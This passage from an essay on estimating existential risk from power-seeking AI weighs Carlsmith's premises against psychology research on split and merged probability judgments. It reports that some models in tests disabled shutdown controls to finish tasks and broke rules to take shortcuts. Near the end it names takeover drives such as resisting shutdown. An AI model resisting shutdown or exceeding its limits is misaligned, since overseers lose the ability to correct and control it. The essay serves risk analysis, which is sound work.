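Carlsmith's version of the argument avoids part of Thorstad's objection. Thorstad's pursuit claims concern a wide range of agents, but Carlsmith requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, which is much easier to satisfy. If each of 100 systems had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. As with separate AI projects, correlated behaviour would lower this figure, but it could still be far above 1%.

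Carlsmith also has one premise for power-seeking that causes more than $1 trillion of damage and another for that power-seeking growing into full disempowerment. A reader who accepts Thorstad's distinction can therefore give the damage premise a high probability and the disempowerment premise a low one. The estimate then still includes some of the doubt, but in a later factor.

If only a few systems seek power, people and other AI systems have a better chance of stopping them. Someone who gives the damage premise a high probability because it requires only "some" systems should therefore give a lower probability to the later claim that the problem grows to full disempowerment.

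However, Carlsmith's argument may not require catastrophic pursuit as Thorstad defines it. Carlsmith says that power-seeking could disempower humanity "in aggregate", which allows for many systems that each take a limited amount of power. Bales likewise allows that many systems with modest goals could together take the resources that people need. Humanity could then lose control without any single system trying to take full control, so a catastrophe could happen even if Thorstad's strongest claim were false.

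Carlsmith's disempowerment premise still combines doubt about how much power the systems would seek with doubt about whether anyone could stop them. One person might think that, given serious damage, there is a 50% chance that the systems seek enough power to disempower humanity and an 80% chance that they succeed if they do. Another might put these chances at 80% and 50%. Both give the premise a 40% probability, but evidence about the goals of AI systems should affect their estimates differently. If both became certain that the systems would seek that much power, the first person should move to 80% and the second only to 50%.

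### One figure of 65%, or three that multiply to 36%

An invented example shows how much the power premise could hide. Suppose that a person gives it 65%. The same person then unpacks it and gives these probabilities, each on the assumption that the earlier claims are true:

- Power is useful for most of the goals that advanced AI systems will have (90%).
- The systems pursue power (80%).
- They pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity (50%).

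The product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%. Whether this conflicts with the single figure depends on what the person meant by "seek power".

If they meant only that AI systems will pursue some power, the comparable figure is 90% × 80%, or 72%. The single judgment of 65% is slightly low, but this does no harm as long as a later premise includes the doubt about how far the systems will go. A larger error arises if the meaning changes between premises. If the next premise is that systems that try to disempower humanity will succeed, and the person assigns it 60%, the single figure gives 65% × 60%, or 39%, while the separate figures give 36% × 60%, or about 22%. The estimate nearly doubles because the person used the probability of ordinary power-seeking as the probability of attempted takeover.

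If the person meant catastrophic pursuit all along, the 65% and the 36% do conflict, and other routes can explain only part of the difference. AI systems might try to disempower humanity even if power weren't useful for most of their goals, for example because someone had trained them to want power for its own sake. But the person gives only a 10% chance that power isn't useful for most goals, so this route can add at most 10 percentage points to the 36%. Systems that don't pursue power at all add nothing, because they can't pursue it catastrophically. The highest figure consistent with the three probabilities is therefore 46%.

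Reluctance to give high probabilities doesn't explain the conflict either. In the earlier model, undoing the one-fifth pull toward 50% raises the product from 36% to 44%, but it also raises the single figure from 65% to 69%. The common-cause argument doesn't explain the conflict, because the three probabilities are already conditional on one another.

To keep 65% for catastrophic pursuit without changing the 90% or the 80%, the person would have to raise the last factor from 50% to about 90%. Good evidence for that would be signs that the most capable systems have open-ended goals, that some will have a realistic chance of near-absolute power, and that their other values are too weak to restrain them. Signs that training gives systems values that still hold when large gains are available, or that rivals would inflict heavy losses on any system that tried to seize power, would support 36%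 or less. Turner's theorem bears mostly on the 90% and the 80%. Even if it raised both to 100%, the product would be only 50%.

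## What experiments show about merged and split judgments

Someone who gives the power premise 65%, but whose figures for its parts multiply to 36%, has made a mistake. Psychologists have produced contradictions like this in many experiments, including some where they knew the true probability and could tell which figure was wrong. The direction of the error depends on how the parts combine. People tend to overestimate the probability of an event that requires several things to happen together. When an event can happen in any of several ways, they tend to give it a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they give those ways.

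### Events that require several things at once

In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) tested about 200 paid volunteers, mostly students, with sets of three spinners. Each spinner had a black sector, and the volunteers estimated the chance that all three arrows would stop on black. One group saw three percentages instead of spinners. The true chances were 0.2%, 1.6% and 12.5%. The chance of all three stopping on black can never be higher than the chance for the least likely spinner alone, but only 22% of the volunteers kept to this limit in all 12 sets, and 45% exceeded it in two sets or fewer.

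The volunteers who exceeded the limit in at least ten sets gave an average estimate of 34%, when the true average was under 5%. Those who mostly respected the limit averaged 7%, but even they put the 0.2% events at 1% or more. Both groups judged single spinners fairly accurately and about equally well, so the error came from combining the three chances. An imaginary prize of $100 made no consistent difference, which suggests that wishful thinking did not cause the error.

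The more careful volunteers gave estimates about twice as high for three equal spinners as for three very unequal ones with the same joint chance. A 12.5% chance can come from three spinners at 50%, for example, or from spinners at 25%, 59% and 84%. People seem to notice one small sector more easily than moderate doubt about every part. Readers may therefore find an argument more convincing if its doubt is spread evenly over several premises than if one premise is obviously weak, even when the premises' probabilities multiply to the same number.

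Fischhoff also describes an earlier experiment by Paul Slovic, in which people were much more willing to bet on four events that all had to happen than on one event with the same chance of winning. By that pattern, a bet that needs four 70% events would attract more people than a bet on a single 24% event. A list of likely-looking steps can thus make the conclusion seem more probable if people don't multiply the probabilities of the steps. The multiple-stage fallacy makes the conclusion seem less probable because the person who commits it does multiply them.

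The Linda problem, the best-known evidence on joint probabilities, is less useful here. In it, many people judge that a woman who sounds like a feminist is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* notes that most psychological studies ask only for a comparison like this, which can show that people make an error but not how large it is.

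In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) measured how people estimate single and combined probabilities learned from experience. In their first experiment, 29 students in Basel watched a computer draw marbles from five coloured boxes, 40 marbles from each. The students then estimated the chance of drawing a solid or a striped marble from one box, and of drawing particular combinations from two boxes. They went through the procedure twice and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

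The students' joint estimates were on average 18 percentage points too high the first time and 17 the second. About half of these estimates broke the same rule that Fischhoff's volunteers had broken. Watching more draws helped them rank the combinations correctly but did not reduce the overestimation.

Nilsson and colleagues explain the error by a habit of averaging. In their model, a person who should multiply two probabilities instead calculates

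judged probability of both = β × (lower probability) + (1 − β) × (higher probability)

where β is between 0.5 and 1, so that the less likely event counts for at least as much as the other. With β at 0.8, the value they used, events of 50% and 80% get a joint estimate of 56%, when the correct answer is 40%. This formula predicted most participants' answers better than multiplication did.

If people also average four probabilities, someone who gives each of four drives a 70% probability will give 70% to a merged premise that means "all four".

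In a second experiment, Nilsson and colleagues gave people memory aids that kept the separate probabilities in view. With the aids, people overestimated less, and their answers came closer to the result of multiplying the probabilities. An estimator who merges several premises therefore has a reason to keep the separate figures visible.

The Basel students also made the error that pessimists attribute to long lists. On average, they put the chance of a solid marble at about 82% for boxes where it was really 95%, and at 71% where it was 80%. They put the chance of a striped marble at about 25% where it was really 5%. They underestimated the high probabilities and overestimated the low one, with averages between a quarter and a half of the way from the truth to 50%, compared with the one-fifth assumed in the earlier model. If people judged six steps of 95% at 82% each, the product would be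 30% instead of 74%.

With single spinners, Fischhoff's volunteers overestimated the smallest sectors but did not systematically underestimate the large ones. Their results probably differed from those of the students in Basel because the volunteers could see the spinners, while the students had to remember what they had watched. Faulty memory alone can make people overestimate small chances and underestimate large ones, since an estimate of a 95% chance can be far too low but only slightly too high. Nobody can see the probability that an AI system will seek power, so the marbles are probably the better comparison.

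### Events that can happen in several ways

People tend to give a higher total probability when they judge the parts of a category separately than when they judge the category as a whole. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked for the probability that a death was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When people instead judged heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%, even though the three categories together cover the same deaths.

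Tversky and Koehler concluded that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description brings more evidence to mind. In their theory, the judged probability of a hypothesis H, as opposed to an alternative A, is

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s is the support, or strength of evidence, that a person sees for each description. Suppose a reader sees support of 3 for "advanced AI systems will seek power" and 2 for the alternative, which gives 60%. If a writer lists ways of seeking power, such as blocking shutdown or taking money, the support might rise from 3 to 4, and the probability to 67%. If the writer instead lists ways the claim could fail, such as systems that have no long-term goals, the support for the alternative might rise from 2 to 3, and the probability would fall to 50%. The reader would have learned nothing new in either case, except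 perhaps a possibility they had overlooked.

Doctors show the same effect. For *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list, which also named appendicitis and two other conditions. Physicians with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, while those with the long list gave the three added conditions and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The probability of gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

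Some of these doctors may simply have forgotten about appendicitis, but forgetting can't explain a second result. Redelmeier and colleagues told 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a man with a heart attack, and asked each of them for the probability of just one outcome:

- He dies in hospital (14%).
- He leaves hospital but dies within a year (26%).
- He lives for between one and ten years (55%).
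- He lives for more than ten years (69%).

The averages add up to 164%, but they should add up to 100% because exactly one of the outcomes must happen. The physicians surely knew that a patient might live for five years, so they seem to have given too much weight to whichever period the question mentioned. All four averages were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature, so adding up the separate judgments made the total less accurate.

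The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Of 149 medical students in Toronto, half judged the chance that a patient would survive his hospital stay, and half judged the chance that the same patient would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, so asking about an outcome did not by itself inflate its probability. *Medicine in words and numbers*, a 2007 survey, confirms that the excess is larger when the list of competing diagnoses is longer. Its respondents' probabilities added up to more than 100% whether they answered in words, in numbers or with both.

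Mechanics show a related weakness when a list of causes is incomplete. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people use diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) summarise the main experiment in *Facts vs. Fears*. Students saw a diagram of reasons a car might not start and estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each branch. One group saw six branches, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, plus "all other problems". Two other groups saw only three of the six, along with that catch-all branch.

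Students who saw the full diagram assigned about 8% to "all other problems". One shortened version left out branches to which those students had assigned another 39%, so "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%, but it only doubled. The students who saw the shortened version spread the rest among the remaining branches. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

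In a follow-up, people who saw a diagram with some causes omitted also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start at all. Splitting one branch into two made people think it more important, but adding detail to the existing branches had little effect. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased by omitted branches, but even they did not adjust fully.

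These results give some reason to distrust an estimator's impression that a list of premises covers nearly every route to catastrophe. Even someone who checks the list against plausible stories, as Carlsmith did, is likely to think first of the stories it describes.

In Fischhoff's spinner experiment, volunteers made a similar error about events that could happen in more than one way. They also judged the chance of winning on at least one of the 12 sets, which was really about 46%. Their answers were lower than their own estimates for the separate sets implied. People who gave each set about 34% should have considered at least one win nearly certain. Fischhoff warns that the mental arithmetic is hard and that only the broad pattern matters. That pattern still fits the other results, so people who judge a premise meaning "at least one dangerous drive" as a whole are likely to give it too low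 a figure.

### When more detail lowers the judgment

Unpacking does not always raise an estimate. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) gave 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States short descriptions of people or situations. One described Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that Sarah "hates some types of pets". Others judged a version that named a typical example, "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or an unlikely one, "horses or some other types of pets".

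The average across all such questions was 56% with no example and 57% with a typical one, but only 45% with an unlikely one. Naming an example doesn't change the correct answer, because the question still covers every pet. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people judge a general description by its typical cases, so naming a typical case adds nothing and naming an unlikely one lowers the estimate. They had earlier found the same effect with the category that Tversky and Koehler used. Students thought "death from a natural cause" more probable than death from asthma, flu or some other natural cause.

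Many readers can easily imagine an AI system acquiring money or computing power, but the drive to protect its utility function from being changed may strike them as strange. They could therefore assign a lower probability to a premise that says "AI systems will seek power, for example by protecting their utility functions" than to one that gives no example.

Numbers can lower a judgment even when causes alone would raise it. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told online participants that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. The participants then marked the likelihood on an unnumbered scale, which Karmarkar and Kupor read as running from 0 to 100. The 376 people in the analysis gave these average ratings:

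| What people read besides the 58% total | Average rating |
|---|---|
| One species of flea causes all the infections | 56 |
| Seven species cause them, with no separate probabilities | 61 |
| Seven species cause them, each with its own probability | 48 |

In another experiment, a medicine caused headaches in 70% of people through one protein. When Karmarkar and Kupor added a second protein that caused headaches in a further 0.001%, the average risk rating fell from 7.5 to 6.9 out of 10, although the true risk had gone up. They think small probabilities prompt people to consider why the outcome might not happen.

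In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) found a simpler explanation for much of this. They reanalysed the original data and saw that most people had answered close to the stated total, while a small group had given very low answers. They then repeated the flea experiment and asked people to explain their ratings. Those who mentioned the 58% showed no effect. Some of the others had averaged the seven separate probabilities, which gives about 8%, when they should have added them.

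This error probably affects readers of AI risk estimates more than the people who make them. Someone who publishes an estimate normally does the arithmetic on paper. But a reader who sees three independent routes to catastrophe at 10% each, with no total, may estimate the total risk at near 10% when the correct total is 27%.

### Whether splitting makes estimates more accurate

Most of these experiments show that describing an event in two ways leads to different figures, but they don't settle which description to use. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested accuracy directly, though with quantities rather than probabilities. They asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities. Some people gave a single estimate, and others estimated several components, which MacGregor and Armstrong then multiplied together. The table gives the typical error as a factor, so 2 means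 an estimate that was twice or half the true value.

| Quantity | True value | Error with one estimate | Error with split estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
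| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| US car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting improved estimates of five of the six very large quantities and worsened estimates of three of the four smaller ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large quantities as roughly 20-fold, but they got this figure by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them gives a median improvement of about fourfold. Only three of the five gains were statistically significant, and only one of the three losses was, for the estimate of Argentine immigrants.

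The pattern makes sense if people can't judge numbers in the millions directly but can reason about the components. MacGregor and Armstrong expect the same pattern for tiny numbers, such as a chance of one in ten million. If the true probability of AI catastrophe were that small, splitting the estimate would probably help, because few people can judge such a small probability directly. Their results give no such reason to split a probability of 5% or 50%.

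They also list conditions for success. The whole must be hard to estimate, the parts must be easier, and the errors in the parts should not all go in the same direction. AI risk clearly meets the first condition, but it is much less clear that it meets the second. Judging whether AI systems will pursue power, given that power would be useful to them, may be no easier than judging whether they will pursue it at all.

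The condition about errors is even harder to meet, because a person who is too pessimistic about AI in general will probably be too pessimistic about several premises. Overestimating each of six factors by 20% makes the product about three times its true value, and underestimating each by 20% makes it about a quarter of its true value. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel.

Evidence about multiplied probabilities is much scarcer. The pseudonymous writer niplav looked for it in *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post quotes a 2006 survey of forecasting research, which found surprisingly few comparisons between split and whole forecasts. The survey's successful cases mostly involved splitting a time series into parts, such as a trend and seasonal changes, and estimating each separately. As niplav points out,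 this is very different from multiplying the probabilities of steps toward an event that either happens or does not. The post was originally more critical of splitting, but niplav changed its title after a commenter observed that the evidence *against* the method was just as weak.

niplav proposes a small experiment in which four forecasters make 70 forecasts, spending 20 minutes on each and choosing at random whether to split the question. The work would take them less than six hours, but it could detect only a large difference. Forecasters often measure accuracy by the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If these scores typically vary by about 0.2 from one question to another, the difference between two groups of 35 forecasts has a standard error of about 0.05. A real improvement of 0.05 would then be hard to tell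 from luck. Having different forecasters answer each question in both forms would make the comparison sharper.

### From laboratory questions to arguments about AI

Which experiments apply to the power premise depends on what someone means by it. If it means that AI systems will pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity, several things must all be true, as with the spinners. The person in the earlier example gave those things probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50%. Their plain average is 73%, or 57% if the lowest figure gets four-fifths of the weight. The person's single figure of 65% lies between the two, so averaging could easily have produced it. In this case, the experiments suggest that the product, 36%, is the better estimate, provided that the three separate figures are sound. If the premise means only that AI systems will have at least one dangerous drive, the studies of natural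 deaths and car trouble are more relevant, and they suggest that the single figure will be too low.

The spinners and boxes were independent, so the correct answer was always the product of their probabilities. Premises about AI probably share causes, so averaging would exaggerate their joint probability less than if they were independent.

The people in these experiments also knew what the parts were, whereas the premise "AI systems will seek power" doesn't list any, and a reader may never think of them. If Hadjichristidis and colleagues are right that people judge a general description by its typical cases, a reader's estimate will depend on which case they imagine. Someone who thinks of simulated agents hoarding blocks in a game of hide and seek may find the premise almost certain, while someone who thinks of a machine taking over the world may not.

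In a written argument, an estimator can put a probability on each premise and multiply them with a calculator, so the tendency to average seen in the laboratory can distort only the estimate for a merged premise. The separate estimates can still be too close to 50%, as they were for the marbles.

Expertise is unlikely to remove these problems. The mechanics and physicians had years of experience with real cars and patients, and they still made large errors. Specialists on AI risk have had less chance to learn from their mistakes, because they have never seen whether an advanced system would seize power. However, they may spend months on a question, while most of the participants were students or online workers who spent a few minutes on each one.

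Unlike the physicians, who each judged only one version of a question, an author estimating AI risk can estimate both the merged premise and its parts, notice any difference between the two figures, and look for the cause. Researchers could test the effect directly by randomly giving AI specialists either the power premise or its separate claims. That would show how much merging changes their estimates, but not which estimate is closer to the truth.

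## Carlsmith's estimate with six premises and with three

Carlsmith is one of the few people who have estimated AI risk with both a longer and a shorter argument. These are his 2021 figures for the longer one, each conditional on the earlier premises being true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | AI may progress too slowly |
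| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of specialised systems may do the same work |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive | 40% | Training against visible power-seeking, together with ordinary testing, may remove most of the danger |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures may prompt a response first |
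| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | A future run by AI systems might still be a good one |

The product of the six probabilities is 5.1%. In an appendix, Carlsmith shortens the argument to three premises. The first is unchanged, at 65%. The second is the old third premise, now at 35%. The third is that deployed, power-seeking systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe, at 20%. The product is 4.6%, which Carlsmith also rounds to 5%.

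This agreement is weak evidence that the number of premises doesn't matter, because Carlsmith checked his figures against each other instead of judging the shorter argument afresh. He writes that he tried to make his probabilities consistent across the versions. He also doubts that the exercise did much to prevent bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. He lowered 40% to 35% because the shorter version no longer assumes strong incentives, and without them a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive. By the chain rule, 35% is the right figure if the premise has a 15% chance of being true when incentives are weak, because 80% × 40% + 20% × 15% = 35%.

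The three-premise estimate is still slightly lower than the six-premise one, though it should be at least as high, because it covers the same catastrophes plus any that happen without strong incentives. Rounding probably explains the remaining gap. All the premise probabilities are multiples of five percentage points, and using 25% for the last premise would have given 5.7%.

Even fresh judgments might not have revealed much. Suppose Carlsmith's six figures came from the person in the earlier model, whose estimates fall one fifth of the way from the truth toward 50%. The true product would then be about 5.8% (counting the 95% as a true 100%). The same person would get 7.2% by judging three premises, with the second and third merged into one and the last three merged into another. Carlsmith says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations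 seem important, so a rise from 5.1% with six premises to 7.2% with three would be hard to notice.

### Soares's figures for both versions

Soares also used both versions and did not try to make them agree. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a product of 77%. He later guessed that the six-premise version would give him a lower number. He then quickly chose six figures, to the nearest five percentage points: 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, for a product of 69%.

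The fall from 77% to 69% fits the theory that people are reluctant to give high probabilities, but splitting the premises accounts for only about half of it. Soares was certain that there would be strong incentives, so the premise about the difficulty of alignment means the same thing in both versions. Yet he gave it 95% with three premises and then 90% with six. If he had kept to 95%, the six-premise product would have been 73%.

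The other four points come from the last premise of the short version. Soares gave it 95% as a whole but about 90% when it was split into three steps. Rounding could explain this too, because two of the steps would have needed about 97.5% each to match the 95%, and he was choosing between 95% and 100%. He also expected the result before he calculated it. His figures show how a longer list can lower a confident person's estimate, but they are poor evidence of how large the effect is.

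### How much the power premise matters in these figures

Carlsmith and Soares varied the number of steps in the whole argument, so neither comparison tests whether merging the drives raises the estimate. Power-seeking is already a single idea in both versions, with no separate premises about self-preservation or resource acquisition. Other restatements also treat power as one step. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument into preconditions, misalignment, power-seeking and existential consequences.

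If Carlsmith's fourth premise, the power premise, were certain, his estimate would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%. If the premise were instead split into four independent drives, each 70% likely, the chance that all four hold would be 24%, and his estimate would fall to 1.9%. The choice between a merged premise and a badly split one could change his estimate by a factor of about four, with the fall from 5.1% larger than the rise.

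But little of the 35% doubt in the fourth premise concerns the drives. Carlsmith attributes it mainly to society's response to earlier failures, to limits on what the systems can do or how far ahead they plan, and to people's strong incentives to prevent such damaging mistakes. His doubt about whether systems will tend to seek power at all is mostly in the third premise. He thinks removing many of these tendencies in training may not be "that hard".

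### The range of 1% to 40% and the later revisions

Carlsmith tested his estimate by giving every premise a low probability and then a high one. The product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Six premises at 46% each multiply to about 1%, and six at 86% each multiply to about 40%. He also said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

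In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without saying which premises had changed. Raising the probabilities of the first two could not have been enough, because the product is 9.9% even with both at 100%. Either he had also raised the probability of at least one later premise, or he was giving more weight to catastrophes outside the argument.

His replies to Soares suggest one candidate. Soares had argued that few AI systems would be able to cause a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. Carlsmith was sympathetic, and said he had been thinking of changing the fifth premise to reflect a closer connection between great damage and full disempowerment. The probability of that premise would have had to rise from 40% to 78% to bring the total to 10% by itself.

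Carlsmith has since cut the report to less than half its length. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith (2023) announced that it would appear in a book from Oxford University Press, and the book, *Essays on Longtermism*, came out in September 2025. rileyharris's *Summary* (2023) of the shorter version, on which Carlsmith was asked to comment, condenses the argument to three events and puts the chance of all three by 2070 at more than 10%. Carlsmith doesn't seem to have published new figures for the separate premises, so the total doesn't show whether he changed his mind about power-seeking.

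### Other people's estimates

Open Philanthropy paid for or requested reviews from philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), which he updated until 2023, collects their probabilities. The table covers everyone who gave figures for at least the first five premises. The last column multiplies each person's probabilities for the premises after the second, to show what their figures imply if the first two are true.

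| Reviewer | Power premise (4) | Overall estimate | Product of premises 3 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 30% | 0.00002% | 0.00015% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 50% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 65% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 21 superforecasters (medians) | 25% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 10% | 2% | 5% |
| David Wallace (no figure for premise 6) | 95% | 2% | 21% |
| Christian Tarsney | 40% | 3.5% | 8% |
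| Joseph Carlsmith | 65% | 5% | 10% |
| Neel Nanda | 63% | 9% | 28% |
| Ben Levinstein | 80% | 12% | 23% |
| Eli Lifland | 90% | 30% | 51% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 90% | 65% | 63% |
| Nate Soares | 95% | over 77% | 81% |

The probability someone gives the power premise is a poor guide to their overall estimate. Wallace gave it 95% and the anonymous engineer gave it 10%, yet both arrived at 2% overall. Wallace's total was low mostly because he gave only a 10% chance that anyone would build APS systems by 2070. Thorstad's total was tiny mainly because he gave 0.1% to alignment being difficult and 0.5% to full disempowerment.

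Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, assigned probabilities to the six premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got a total of 3%. He then decided that he had underestimated the power premise and raised the total to about 4%. Someone judging the same premises independently can therefore get a figure close to Carlsmith's, but if the list biases people, it would have biased both of them.

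In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland objected that the six premises describe what a catastrophe requires, when people should also ask what it would take to reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely. He thought this framing could push Carlsmith, the reviewers and the readers toward low estimates. His own overall figure still matches the product of his six probabilities.

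Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He had raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern, so he may have been correcting for it. He may also have been counting catastrophes that the premises leave out. The two figures alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

The closest thing to a test with a group is a survey of superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy on earlier questions and recruited by the forecasting company Good Judgment. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). Their median probabilities for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.2%. Their median probability for all six being true was 1%, five times as high. The survey included a direct question about whether multiplying their probabilities gave a different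 answer from estimating the whole.

That gap doesn't prove that any forecaster was inconsistent, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the forecasters' own products. Suppose one person gives two premises probabilities of 90% and 20%, a second gives them 20% and 90%, and a third gives both 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. But the three people's own products are 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median product is 18%.

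The superforecasters also answered a more general question, giving a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200. Together these imply a 2.4% chance of both. This is higher than the 1% for the six premises, as a critic of long lists would expect, but the question allows 130 more years and doesn't require the catastrophe to follow Carlsmith's steps. Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat in response. He found few of the written arguments persuasive, and he regarded the last premise as largely a matter of ethics, where forecasting skill is less relevant.

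### Counting the first two premises as true

By late 2026, the first two premises look true. Carlsmith's first premise requires systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, engineering or hacking. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, as saying that models "are getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". Altman has a commercial reason to say this, but AI systems have also settled mathematical problems that specialists had worked on for decades.

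The premise also requires that an AI can plan and that it accurately understands how power would help its plans. AI agents now carry out long software projects with little help. In the office tasks of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, some models disabled the controls that were about to shut a machine down, usually to finish the job. Understanding a shutdown timer may be far from understanding power over people, but Carlsmith requires only a reasonably accurate understanding, and current models can explain in detail how companies and governments gain influence.

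The second premise is easier to accept. Carlsmith doubted it mainly because collections of narrow, specialised systems might do most of the work. Companies are instead competing to sell general-purpose agents, which shows that the incentives to build them are strong.

With both premises at 100%, the original figures for the other four give

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 9.9%

The estimate almost doubles, although no opinion about power-seeking has changed. The three-premise version gives only 7% because it has no separate premise about incentives to count as true. Accounting for the incentives requires raising the 35% back to 40% and the 20% to about 25%, which gives 9.9% again. In this case, the longer list makes it easier to see where new evidence belongs.

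### Whether the later probabilities should rise too

On the multiple-stage objection, 9.9% is still too low. If people adjust too little when they only suppose that earlier steps have happened, as the students in Zhao and colleagues' election experiment did, then Carlsmith's later figures were too low from the start, and anyone who now learns that the early steps have happened should raise them. Raising the probabilities of the third, fourth and fifth premises by ten points each would bring the total from 9.9% to 18%.

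But Carlsmith's later probabilities already assume that the first two premises are true. If he made that assumption properly, learning that they are true is no reason to change those probabilities. Raising the estimate further would require evidence beyond the fact that APS systems exist and people want to build them.

The arrival date is such evidence. Carlsmith's figures cover every possible arrival date up to 2070, including many that would leave only a few years for a catastrophe before the deadline. Arrival by 2026 leaves more than forty years for a catastrophe, but less time for research beforehand. Carlsmith noted, when explaining his 40% for the third premise, that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment. Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if artificial general intelligence came after 2070.

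AronT's argument for deferring to a forecaster who keeps being right also applies here. Someone in 2021 might have thought there was a 20% chance that Kokotajlo's figures were right and an 80% chance that Carlsmith's were. Kokotajlo gave the first two premises a joint probability of 69%, and Carlsmith 52%. When both premises turn out true, the chance that Kokotajlo is right rises only to 25%, and the estimate from the remaining premises rises from 20% to 23%. The change is small because Kokotajlo and Carlsmith did not disagree much about the first two premises.

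Carlsmith and Kokotajlo probably disagreed more about timing. Kokotajlo expected APS systems by about 2030. If his view made arrival by 2026 five times as likely as Carlsmith's did (an invented ratio), the chance that he is right rises to 56%, and the estimate to 39%. Most of the increase then depends on the assumption that skill at predicting AI progress carries over to predicting how hard AI is to control. The reviews give some reason to doubt this, because an anonymous computer scientist was more than 99% sure of the first premise but put the total probability below 0.001%.

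There is also some direct evidence about the later premises, and it is mixed. Models understand instructions well, which supports people who expected alignment to be manageable, but they still break rules in tests when a shortcut is useful. No AI system has caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. That should lower the probability of the fourth premise slightly, though a few years without such damage, out of more than forty, are weak evidence. Soares would not have expected such damage as a warning anyway.

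A figure somewhat above 10% therefore seems a reasonable reading of Carlsmith's argument today, mainly because so much time remains before 2070. The multiple-stage objection could justify a much larger increase only if Carlsmith neglected what the early premises imply when he chose his original figures, and the published numbers don't show that he did.

### Froolow's lower figure of 1.6%

A 2022 reanalysis by the health economist Froolow supports the opposite conclusion. Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The respondents assumed that artificial general intelligence would exist and gave probabilities for six further steps, adapted from Carlsmith's. Multiplying the average answers gives about 9.7%.

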